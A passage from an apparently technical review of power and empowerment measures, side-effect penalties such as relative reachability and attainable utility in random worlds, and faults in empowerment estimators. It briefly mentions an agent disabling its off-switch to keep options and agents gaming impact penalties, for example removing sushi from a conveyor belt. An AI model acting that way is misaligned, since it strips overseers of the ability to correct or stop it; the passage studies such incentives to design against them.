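The model also assumes that the machine values only the person's current power. If the machine valued later power too, it would ask more often, because completing an irreversible task ends the person's chance to choose. It would have this reason to delay even if the person never made mistakes, so it might ask for more confirmation than the person needs.

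Above all, the calculation treats each mistake as independent of the last. If instead one person in ten has misread the labels and believes the button for A is the button for B, that person will confirm the wrong command every time. The discounted chance of success is then 0.9γ^k, which is 0.891 with no confirmation and 0.882 with one, so asking for confirmation only adds delay.

### Swapped controls

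Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces to show an extreme case of consistent mistakes. The normal interface is the two-goal one described earlier, which succeeds 90% of the time and whose outcome carries 0.9 bits about the goal. The permuted interface swaps the results of pursuing the two goals. If the user acts as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits for an observer who knows about the swap, but the user never succeeds.

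Empowerment is also 0.9 bits on both interfaces, since exchanging two inputs doesn't change a channel's capacity. Reachability and ordinary POWER are the same on both too, because pressing the opposite button on the permuted interface still reaches each goal with probability 0.9. The attainment measure separates the interfaces only because it assumes that the user keeps pressing the old buttons. If it modelled an ideal user, it would also score them equally, so the example doesn't simply favour measures based on goals over measures based on information.

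How much the swap matters therefore depends on whether the user can learn. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling people as following habit with some probability and deliberating otherwise. If deliberation always finds the right button, this model gives the following results on the permuted interface.

| How often the user follows the old habit | Chance of attaining the goal | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
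|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half the time | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A half-adapted user presses each button equally often whatever the goal is, so the goal can't be inferred from the outcome. The user still succeeds far more often than someone who never adapts.

Someone who switches buttons after the first visibly wrong result will succeed about 89 times in 100 attempts, compared with 90 on the normal interface. A user who can't see the results, or who has only one attempt, has no chance to correct the mistake.

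Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, make the same observation about keyboards. Randomly rearranging the keys preserves the information that a keypress carries about the typed character, but makes typing harder. They propose to detect the difference from behaviour, on the assumption that users adapt partly to any interface and give noisier commands on an unintuitive one. For a command x that changes the state from s to s′, their score is

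I(x; s, s′) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′|s).

The second term measures how much the command influences the next state, and rearranging the keyboard can leave it unchanged. The first term falls when the user's commands in a given state become erratic. It also falls if the user gives up and always issues the same command, so an interface can't score well by frustrating the user into doing that.

The evidence supports this as a rough guide. Reddy and colleagues analysed 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games through various keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces. The rank correlation between the score and task success averaged 0.43, and in each of the five domains the highest-scoring interface also had the highest task reward. In a second study, 12 people controlled a cursor with a perturbed mouse while an algorithm adjusted the interface to raise the score.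 In under 30 minutes, the algorithm found interfaces that let people reach their targets faster than a random interface did.

Their assumption covers confused users, like the half-adapted one in the table, but not users who are consistently wrong, whose commands are as orderly as an expert's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer attainment because it drops to zero under a complete swap without any assumption that users become noisy. But attainment also depends on an assumption about what users will do, and the drop is temporary for a user who learns the swap.

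### What the environment offers and what the user manages

Defenders of empowerment can reply that it is meant to measure what the environment offers, not to predict anyone's success, so a particular user's failure to take up what is offered is no objection. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the behaviour that achieves capacity as a device for scoring a state and don't claim that a person would act that way. The same defence can be made for ordinary POWER and for maximum reaching probabilities.

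The reply is sound when users have time to learn or when nobody knows who the users will be. Someone choosing a keyboard layout to use for decades should care more about what a practised typist can do with it than about the first week. Ordinary POWER also suits an agent whose skill is likely to improve. At Turner and colleagues' fork, a beginner has more power on the left, but the right offers more if the beginner might later discover the two rare actions.

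Empowerment is a poor measure of whether a change will leave a particular person better or worse off now. Swapping the brake and the accelerator preserves every driver's empowerment, but a driver who has to stop in the next two seconds can't benefit from what they could learn with practice. A machine that decides how many options to show someone, or whether to check a command before doing something irreversible, needs information about how that person is likely to act.

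That knowledge can be wrong, and empowerment avoids this risk. If the machine believes β is 2 when it is really 3, it offers 6 options and the person's goal-attainment power is 1.94 bits instead of 2.40. If it believes β is 4, it offers 54 options and the person's power is 2.03 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour, which would let a machine overrate the power it gives people.

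Calculating POWER for both an ideal chooser and the actual person can show what to fix. With the slipping buttons, both scores are 0.68, so only repairing the buttons would help, not practice. With perfect buttons and an error-prone person, the ideal score is 0.80 and the actual score is 0.68, and training or clearer labels could recover the difference.

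## Penalties for lost options when the world is random

Designers can also use measures of power to restrain a machine. A robot that carries a box across a room by the shortest path may break a vase because nobody mentioned the vase in its reward function. Listing everything the robot shouldn't damage is impractical, so some researchers penalise the loss of options instead. Breaking the vase makes some states unreachable and some goals unattainable, so the robot incurs a penalty even if the designers didn't foresee which ones.

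### The two penalties

The starting state is a poor baseline for measuring a loss when things also change by themselves. When Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a conveyor belt carrying a sushi dish to a hungry customer, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt puts the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, given everything the agent has already done.

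Let s_t be the actual state and s′_t the state that would have followed from doing nothing. The relative reachability penalty is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states and R is reachability, with or without a discount. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

The attainable utility penalty uses a set of auxiliary goals:

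Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|.

The action value Qᵢ(s,a) is the attainable utility of goal i if the agent starts with action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s,∅), multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from the agent's ordinary reward. They penalize gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling the off-switch to keep its options.

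*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still starts from the formula, but objects that it offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalizing a loss of empowerment. They point out that this penalty would miss an action that makes one state unreachable and another reachable, since empowerment could stay the same.

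### A vase that may break by itself

Suppose a vase breaks with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. There are two states, intact and broken. The agent can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one, so it can reach both states from intact but only broken from broken. Reachability is undiscounted.

The relative reachability formula compares two definite states, so using it in a random world requires a rule for drawing them. If a vase has a 50% chance of breaking and the two states are drawn independently, then a quarter of the time the vase is broken in the actual state and intact in the comparison state. The agent has then lost access to one state out of two, for a penalty of 0.5. In all other cases the penalty is 0, so the expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, even though the agent did nothing.

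There are two ways to correct this. One is to take expectations before comparing. The probability of being able to have an intact vase is 0.5 in both the actual and comparison cases, so the difference is 0. The other is to use the same random draw for both cases, so that the comparison vase breaks exactly when the actual one does and the penalty is always 0.

Now suppose an action raises the risk of breaking from 0.5 to 0.6. With independent draws, the actual vase breaks and the comparison vase survives with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the expected penalty is 0.15. Taking expectations first gives a penalty of (0.5 − 0.4)/2 = 0.05. Shared luck also gives 0.05 if the action breaks every vase that would have broken anyway, plus another tenth of all vases.

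The table adds two more actions, guarding the vase and smashing it. For attainable utility, it uses one goal for each of the two states, worth 1 on arrival, and averages over them. Attainable utility then has the same inputs as relative reachability and differs only in counting gains as well as losses.

| Action | Risk | Relative reachability, independent draws | Relative reachability, either correction | Attainable utility, independent draws | Attainable utility, either correction |
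|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raise the risk | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Smash the vase | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Independent draws can change the agent's choice because they don't add the same amount to every penalty. Under relative reachability, they give the agent a reason to guard the vase, since guarding it lowers the penalty from 0.125 to 0. They also halve the extra penalty for raising the risk, from 0.05 to 0.025. Under attainable utility, the comparison vase has an even chance of being broken, so it differs from the actual vase half the time, whatever the risk. Every action therefore gets the same penalty of 0.25, which can't discourage the agent from smashing the vase.

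### Why the order matters

When the agent does nothing and the draws are independent, the difference in access to an intact vase is +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages to zero. Replacing negative differences with zero before averaging gives 0.25, and taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.5. Dividing by two, the number of states, gives the 0.125 and 0.25 in the table. The order would not matter if the penalty only subtracted. With max or an absolute value, averaging last never gives a smaller penalty than averaging first, and it usually gives a larger one.

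If the penalty depends on sampled states, averaging happens last by default, because the agent receives a penalty after each outcome and learns to minimise the average.

The action-value form avoids this because Qᵢ(s,a) is already an expectation. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such penalties, notes that the comparison state is generally random but the values Qᵢ(s,∅) are not. Doing nothing therefore has a penalty of exactly zero, because the formula subtracts Qᵢ(s,∅) from itself.

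This advantage comes from averaging before comparing, not from attainable utility itself. Reachability can also be averaged first, and attainable utilities can instead be compared between drawn states, as in the table. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the two approaches. It subtracts action values, as Turner and colleagues do, but penalises only negative effects, as relative reachability does.

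Here too, possible reachability doesn't measure the size of the risk. Before the outcome, it gives a penalty of 0 for raising the risk to 0.6, and only certain breakage would bring a penalty, of 0.5. After the outcome, each vase is either intact or broken, so possible reachability gives the same penalties as the maximum reaching probability, which are 0.15 with independent draws and 0.05 with shared luck.

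### Expectations or shared luck

The two corrections agree in the table but not in general. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) discuss a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to interfere in those cases and not to break the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over all cases can't express this, so they argue for comparing the agent's effects with the specific counterfactual that has the same random seed as the actual world.

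With the two states used above, the relative reachability penalties are as follows.

| What the agent does | Independent draws | Expectations first | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops the person, then breaks the vase itself 10% of the time at random | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |

The last row shows the problem with using expectations. The overall risk of the vase breaking is still 10%, but in 9% of cases the agent breaks a vase that would have survived.

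The penalty in the 2020 paper is a reward for being able to complete future tasks that an agent that had done nothing could also complete. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this reward gives no incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, and they leave random worlds to future work. Their general formula multiplies the two agents' probabilities of completing a task, which treats their outcomes as independent. For the task of having an intact vase, ignoring delay, doing nothing would then earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while stopping the person would earn 0.9. If the two agents shared a random seed, either choice would earn 0.9.

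*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparing an action with a default action under the same random factors and counting only the utility lost. It also proves that the default action has zero expected harm in every model.

The shared-luck penalty can't be calculated from transition probabilities alone, because they don't determine how the outcomes with and without the action are related. For risks of 0.5 and 0.6, the penalty could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, depending on how often the action breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. Calculating it requires a causal model of why vases break. A simulator can rerun events with the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulations.

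Shared luck also works badly in chaotic worlds. Suppose gusts from a window break the vase half the time, and any movement in the room changes the air enough to make the next gust a fresh draw. Moving a chair then has a shared-luck penalty of 0.125, although the vase's chance of breaking is still 0.5. Taking expectations first gives a penalty of 0. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) says that an agent with a penalty this sensitive either does nothing or, if λ is low enough to let it act, may cause real damage. The paper adds that the problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

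Naiff and Goel conclude that a penalty should count only predictable effects, which favours comparing expectations. But an agent that breaks a vase at random also has no predictable effect on the overall risk. Expectations are therefore better for effects that nobody could foresee or care about, such as which gust comes next. Comparing outcomes under the same luck is better when it matters who or what caused the breakage.

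### Delayed effects

An agent that drops a vase from a tall building has broken nothing by the next step, and once the vase lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues imagine that the agent does nothing from each of the two states onwards, and they add up the values along the way. If V(s) is the reachability of some target, or the attainable utility of some goal, the rollout value is

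RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γ·RV(I(s)),

where I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. (The printed version has an extra factor of 1−γ in the last term, which doesn't match the definition.)

They state this recursion for deterministic environments, where I(s) is a single state. Their experimental method for estimating reachability also works only in such environments. They left the test in which the agent can disable its off-switch out of their results for the stepwise comparison because that world is not deterministic.

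In a random world, one can replace RV(I(s)) with the average of RV over the possible next states. This accounts for later randomness, but the two starting states are also random, so one has to average over them too before comparing. This repair doesn't work for an older penalty that measures how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the comparison state. That penalty depends on both states at once, so its average depends on how the randomness in the two states is related.

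### Experiments with random dynamics

Most tests of these penalties use small deterministic grids. The main exception is SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns, and may disturb other patterns on the way. Some levels contain spawners, which create live cells at random.

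Because of the spawners, doing nothing has many possible results, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages. They sample 1,000 states after the agent has finished and 1,000 from a run in which it never acted, calculate how often each cell is occupied, and measure the distance between the two averages. Two runs without any action still differed by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. They use the score to test agents, not to train them. They warn that penalties based on reachability are hard to use with random dynamics, since an agent almost never visits the same state twice.

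Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on SafeLife with the attainable utility penalty. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. In the task with spawners, the agent earned points for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas, and the side-effect score measured damage to green cells that did not count toward its reward. Each task generally used four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds for each set and five million training steps.

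With spawners, the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. In a similar task without spawners, the figure for side effects was 28%. A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects well in the static tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when there were spawners.

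These results show that a penalty based on action values can work in a random world, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one random task and the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. None of the agents had a relative reachability penalty or a penalty computed from independent draws, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order of averaging matters in practice.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a network on random behaviour to give higher values to states that tend to come later. They proposed penalising any action that raises this value, without comparing the action to doing nothing. On a 7 × 7 grid with vases, the value jumped by about the same amount each time a vase broke. The jumps were still clearly visible above the noise when they added random numbers to the state. Adding a clock made the value also rise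 steadily with time.

Because only rises count toward the penalty, noise that averages to zero still increases the average penalty, just as it does with independent draws. Without a comparison, the agent also gets a penalty when a vase breaks by itself, which gives it a reason to guard the vase.

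## Approximations that mistake noise for control

Researchers rarely compute empowerment exactly in large or continuous worlds, because that would take a full table of transition probabilities and a search over everything the agent might do. They measure something easier instead. In deterministic worlds, some of these substitutes equal empowerment or rank states in much the same order. When outcomes are random, the same substitutes can give a high score to a state where the agent controls nothing.

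A program counts noise as control when it computes only H(S′), the variety of final states, and drops the second term of I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A). In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so the program gets the right answer. In the lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes, the two terms cancel and the right answer is zero, but the program returns 6.64 bits, slightly more than it would for 99 reliable buttons.

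### Counting and spreading

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant to help a person without giving it the person's goal, by rewarding it for increasing the person's empowerment. In the paper's grid world, blocks trap a simulated person, and only the assistant can move the blocks. To estimate empowerment, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks.

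This method adapts one that Salge and colleagues proposed for deterministic, discrete worlds. In a random world, it measures possible reachability by sampling. A thousand samples from the lottery would almost certainly include all 100 states, so the score would be 6.64 bits.

Counting makes no sense for continuous states, so Du and colleagues use the variance of the final states. For the sliding block, where the agent's aims have a power of 15 cm² and the error has variance N, the variance of the stopping position is 15 + N, which rises as the agent's control gets worse.

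| Standard deviation of error | Variance of final position (cm²) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 16 | 2.00 |
| 2 cm | 19 | 1.12 |
| 4 cm | 31 | 0.48 |
| 8 cm | 79 | 0.15 |

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes weak noise of the same strength everywhere. Under that assumption, N adds the same amount to every state's score, so the ranking still depends on how far the agent can move things. If the noise varies, the assistant has a reason to take the person to where the noise is strongest.

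Variance can also mislead when there is no noise, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If two buttons reliably move a block to places 10 cm apart, the variance of its position is 25 cm². With four buttons that reliably move it to places spaced 1 cm apart in a line, the variance is only 1.25 cm², but empowerment is 2 bits instead of 1.

Variety was a useful guide in the experiments, but they don't show how the assistant would behave if some places were much noisier than others. In the grid world, the simulated person reached the goal in every trial when the assistant used the count, and in 99% or 100% of trials when it used the variance, though more slowly. The other test was a video game in which a player lands a spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot. The randomness Du and colleagues describe was in the simulated pilots, one of which chose a wrong action 30% of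 the time, not in the spacecraft's response to a command. When 20 people played, they landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot that received the variance bonus and 17% with one that didn't.

### Another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also train a helper that doesn't know the goal of the agent it helps, which they call the leader. They define three scores, all based on how the leader actually behaves:

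- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader might be after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Franzmeyer and colleagues show that entropic choice equals empowerment if transitions are deterministic and the maximum over policies is replaced with the leader's own policy. Otherwise, entropic choice can overestimate or underestimate empowerment. Suppose the leader always presses button 1. With four reliable buttons, entropic choice is 0 bits, although empowerment is 2 bits. If 30% of presses instead trigger one of the other three buttons at random, entropic choice rises to 1.36 bits and empowerment falls to 0.64 bits. A helper that maximised entropic choice would therefore have a reason to damage the buttons.

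The researchers did remove one source of unwanted variety by calculating the entropy given the helper's own actions, so the helper can't raise the score by moving at random. To remove the environment's noise as well, they would have to subtract the uncertainty that remains given the leader's actions. They avoided this because they wanted the helper to learn just by watching states change, without a simulator or knowledge of the leader's available actions.

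Immediate choice has a different fault. It ignores the results of actions, so noise can neither raise nor lower it. Someone who presses four buttons equally often has 2 bits of immediate choice whether the buttons work reliably, sometimes misfire or produce random results. Immediate choice can substitute for entropic choice only if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested discrete and entropic choice on grids with deterministic transitions, and all ten runs of each set-up gave the same result. They used immediate choice in their two larger tests, a foraging game and a game of tag. The helper did about as well in the foraging game as one trained on the leader's own reward, and better in tag. The objection about noise applies to the definitions of discrete and entropic choice, but these experiments don't test it.

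Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the method from *AvE* on a grid where the helper could open a door by standing on a switch. The helper opened the door at horizons of two to five steps but not at the others they tried, which went up to twelve. They suggest that the score mixed the helper's empowerment with the leader's. So even in a deterministic world, a person's score on a measure of variety can include changes that someone else controls.

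### Exact capacity for two buttons

When the transition table is known and small, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm avoids these errors. Suppose button 1 always leads to state 1, and button 2 leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for the buttons, then repeats four steps.

1. Average the buttons' outcome distributions, weighted by how often the agent presses each. At first this gives state 1 a probability of 0.75 and state 2 a probability of 0.25.
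2. Calculate each button's relative entropy from that average. For button 1 it is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. For button 2 it is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits.
3. Multiply each button's probability by 2 raised to its relative entropy. This gives 0.667 for button 1 and 0.577 for button 2.
4. Divide both by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. The new probabilities are 0.536 and 0.464.

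| Round | Probability of button 1 | Relative entropy, button 1 | Relative entropy, button 2 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Button 1 gains probability because its results differ more from the average. As the agent presses it more often, the average moves towards its results, until the two relative entropies are equal and no further shift in probability would help.

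Jung and colleagues stop iterating when the estimate changes by less than a chosen amount. A safer rule uses two bounds from the ball described earlier, whose radius is the capacity. In any round, the mutual information is a lower bound on the capacity and the largest relative entropy is an upper bound. After three rounds, the capacity must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

### Why equal use of every action misleads

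Skipping the repeated steps and using the mutual information from the first round, when the agent uses all actions equally, can underestimate the capacity. Jung and colleagues give an example in which 100 actions lead to one state and one other action leads to a different state. With equal use, the agent takes the distinct action once in 101 tries on average, so it nearly always reaches the same state and the mutual information is only 0.055 nats (natural units). The capacity is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent could use the distinct action half the time and divide the other half among the 100 equivalent ones.

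In this example, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs only one update. It multiplies the distinct action's probability by 101 and each of the others by 1.01, which gives the two states equal probability.

Longer scripts cause the same problem even if each step offers only two actions, because many scripts can end in the same trap. In a three-state example from Jung and colleagues, the agent's two actions have different results in the starting state, but many scripts lead to a third state it can't leave. Over five steps, using all 32 scripts equally often gives the equivalent of 1.14 distinguishable outcomes, although the capacity is still equivalent to 2.

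Substitutes that rely on random trajectories have the same weakness. In the 101-action example, the entropy of the final state is also 0.055 nats when the agent chooses each action with equal probability. Measuring variety can therefore exaggerate the agent's control when the world is noisy and understate it when most actions do the same thing.

### Guessing the action from its result

For worlds too large for a table, researchers often train a neural network to guess the action, or the skill, from the result. Let q(a|s′) be the probability that the guesser assigns to action a after seeing state s′. Then

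I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A|S′)].

This is the variational lower bound. The right-hand side equals the mutual information if the guesser's probabilities are the true ones. Otherwise it falls short by the average relative entropy of the true probabilities from the guesser's. (Zhao and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, though they treat the quantity as a lower bound.)

When the four buttons that slip 30% of the time are pressed equally often, a perfect guesser that sees state 1 assigns button 1 a probability of 0.7 and each other button 0.1. The bound is then 0.64 bits, which is the true capacity. A hesitant guesser that assigns 0.4 and 0.2 gives a bound of 0.38 bits. An overconfident one that assigns 0.97 and 0.01 gives −0.02 bits, because each slip carries a large penalty. With four reliable buttons, the overconfident guesser would give 1.96 of the 2 bits. A network trained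 mainly on reliable rooms could therefore make a noisy room look useless.

Gregor and colleagues use this bound to train skills. The agent draws a skill at random, follows it until the skill ends, and receives a reward that increases with the probability the guesser gives to that skill. In one test, they gave the agent 30 skills on a grid where a random push followed 20% of moves, and the agent learned to end each skill in its own small region. With 30 skills, the score can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, however much control the grid offers.

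The bound can appear to fail if the guesser is scored on the results it learned from. Suppose it memorises 50 presses in the lottery. Most results occur only once among them, so it can usually recall which of four buttons came before each one. It would score over 1.5 bits on those presses but average 0 at best on new ones.

### The bias that Kwon corrected

Gregor and colleagues also proposed a second algorithm that needs no fixed list of skills. It treats the entire trajectory as the option, including every action the agent took and every state it passed through. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, found that the algorithm's reward is incomplete when results are random. For a trajectory that ends in state s_f, the full reward has two sums:

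Σ log [p(aₜ | hₜ, s_f) / p(aₜ | hₜ)] + Σ log [p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)],

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to time t. The sum over actions measures how much easier the agent's choices are to predict once one knows where the trajectory ended. The sum over states does the same for the results of those choices. In a deterministic world the results were already certain, so the sum over states is zero. The original algorithm leaves it out everywhere, and Kwon calls the omission a variational bias.

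To correct it, Kwon trains two further models to predict the next state, one that is given the final state and one that isn't, and adds a term to the reward, the logarithm of the ratio of their predictions. This version requires the number of states to be known. A second version avoids that by using a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions.

In simple random worlds, both corrected versions reached the highest possible score, while the original algorithm scored lower. On a noisy grid with 35 rooms, the original failed to reach the distant rooms, but the Gaussian version reached them all. When Kwon added a large outside reward for entering one particular room, only the Gaussian version found the best strategy.

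But the correction also brings back the confusion between variety and control. A trajectory includes its final state, so the mutual information between the two is H(S′), the entropy of the final state. Kwon uses this entropy to score the algorithms. For a single press in the lottery, the original reward averages 0 bits and the corrected one 6.64 bits. For the buttons that slip 30% of the time, the averages are 0.64 and 2 bits. The term Kwon restores averages H(S′|A), the same quantity that empowerment subtracts.

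Whether the original reward is biased therefore depends on what it is supposed to estimate. It underestimates the information between trajectories and final states, but in both of these rooms it correctly estimates how much the agent's button determines the result. The test with an outside reward suggests that visiting more varied states helps an agent find valuable ones, which is a benefit for exploration but not evidence of greater control.

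### Later estimators

Zhao and colleagues say that variational bounds often are biased, train unstably and need many samples. They instead train a network to represent the world as a Gaussian channel, in which the result is a matrix times the action sequence, plus noise, and they compute the channel's capacity from the matrix. In the lottery, the actions don't change the average result, so a well-trained network's matrix would be zero, and so would the score.

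However, their method has trouble when the strength of the noise varies. Training fits the matrix to the average result, and the formula for capacity has no term for how much noise each state has. If the sliding block's error grows from 1 cm to 4 cm, the average response to a push stays the same. True empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.48, but the score doesn't change unless the network's internal encoding happens to compensate.

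*Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026, returns to guessing which skill the agent used. Ji and colleagues draw each skill in advance, so the result of a lottery doesn't help a sound guesser identify it. Their skills are continuous vectors, which removes the limit set by a fixed list. The guesser is a network that compares the skill actually used with randomly drawn alternatives and picks the one that best fits the change from the starting state to a later state. Even with a good guesser, the empowerment estimate can be too low if the agent hasn't yet learned its best skills.

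In practice, scores can still be too high for the behaviour they produce. When the measure covered all 42 variables of the simulated robot and ball, one version of the guesser picked up tiny movements and gave a high information estimate without any interesting behaviour. A second version, which didn't condition on the starting state in the same way, avoided this. In the survival game, however, the first version worked best and the second's estimate collapsed. A more flexible guesser made training less stable in every environment. Ji and colleagues therefore also tracked outside evidence, such as the robot's distance from the ball.

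### Rooms for testing an estimator

Testing the methods in a few small rooms with known answers can expose most of these faults. The table shows the result each method would give for one button press if the agent uses four buttons equally often and any networks are perfectly trained.

| Method | Lottery with 100 outcomes | Four reliable buttons | Four buttons, 30% slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact capacity | 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
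| Logarithm of the number of final states | 6.64 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropic choice | 6.64 | 2 | 2 |
| Immediate choice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Guessing a skill chosen in advance | 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Kwon's corrected reward | 6.64 | 2 | 2 |

All figures are in bits. The lottery catches methods that count luck as influence. It should be run with new samples, so that a guesser can't benefit from memory. The reliable buttons catch methods that miss real influence, such as an estimator that always returns zero, which would pass the lottery. The slipping buttons show whether a method responds to the strength of the noise. They are worth running at several slip rates, since the score should fall as the rate rises and reach 0 at 75%. A lower bound may come out below the exact capacity, but if it exceeds the capacity by more than sampling error, something is wrong.

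Two variations catch faults that a single press with four buttons would miss. The first adds 100 copies of button 1 to the reliable room. The capacity stays at 2 bits, but an estimator that weights every button equally drops to 0.23 bits. The second lets the agent wait one step after the lottery and measures the state at the end. The correct score is still 0, but a measure that counts observed noise as influence, as process empowerment does, fails.
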